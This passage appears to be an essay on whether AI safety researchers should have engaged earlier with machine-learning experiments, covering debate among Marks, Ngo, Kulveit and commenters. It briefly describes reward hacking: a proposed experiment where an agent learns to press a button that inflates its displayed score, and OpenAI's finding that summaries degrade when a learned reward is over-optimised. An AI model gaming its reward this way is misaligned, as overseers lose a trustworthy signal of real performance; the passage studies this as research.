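Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, replied that safety and capability are too entangled for researchers to study one and avoid the other. He also defended starting with simple methods. Suppose researchers train a model by having AIs debate in front of human judges, and it does well. Without an ordinary human-feedback model to compare it with, they can't tell whether the debate helped or the human judgments alone would have produced the same result.

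Marks accepted that he would probably have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he wanted the benefits counted too. He argued that present models mostly don't do the damage they could, and that they write out much of their reasoning in language people can check. Ngo answered that much of this was luck, and that nobody can reliably compare the present with a world in which the work never happened. This makes it equally hard to defend or condemn the work by its results. Ngo has good evidence that safety researchers sped up AI, but much less evidence that the world would be safer if they had stayed away.

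Another commenter argued that if AI reaches a given level of ability sooner, the world will have less computing power at that point, so later progress will be slower and people will have more time to respond. The commenter acknowledged that impressive products also attract investment in chips, which works against this effect. A different commenter reported measuring how far safety research overlaps with capability research. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in that study were highly correlated with general ability, so a company could improve them just by building a stronger model.

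Jan Kulveit described how withholding ideas hurt his research group in Prague. In early 2023 the group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, and decided not to publish them. For the next few years it had trouble keeping people and finding money. Kulveit pointed out that researchers get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

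Some replies to *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* questioned whether ideas developed away from machine learning are any better. Ngo had praised people who explain a language model's behaviour by the characters it can play. One critic called their explanations "unfalsifiable just so stories" and thought even typical safety work at companies was more useful. The objection has some force, because researchers who stay away from experiments lose a way of finding out that they are wrong.

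### The version of the charge that survives

Ngo's criticism is a reason not to assume that more contact with machine learning would have been purely beneficial. But nearly everything he describes happened after 2015, and the harm he sees came mainly from building stronger models. Researchers could have studied failures without doing that. A simple form of the delusion box experiment that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed in 2016 was already possible in 2014. Someone could have added a button to a video game that raised the displayed score without any progress in the game, then trained a program like DeepMind's to see when it learned to press the button. The experiment would have done little to make AI more powerful, and Ngo praises this kind of curiosity-driven research, including Owain Evans's later experiments on language models.

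The criticism is therefore only partly right. AI risk thinkers studied learning from early on, and few people foresaw how far deep learning would go. But between late 2012 and the end of 2015, these thinkers did almost no experiments on the safety of neural networks, even though they had access to the networks and some of their theories could already be tested.

A later OpenAI experiment on human feedback gives an idea of what the early theorists missed. Researchers trained language models to write summaries that a learned reward would rate highly. As the researchers optimised harder for that reward, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Theorists had long expected a flawed reward to fail when optimised too hard, but they could not have calculated where the decline would begin. Yudkowsky was pleased that the team had realised "this breaks down if you load it too much" and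 had measured by how much. When a commenter told Ngo about this, he became somewhat more inclined to think that the work on human feedback had been a reasonable bet at the time.
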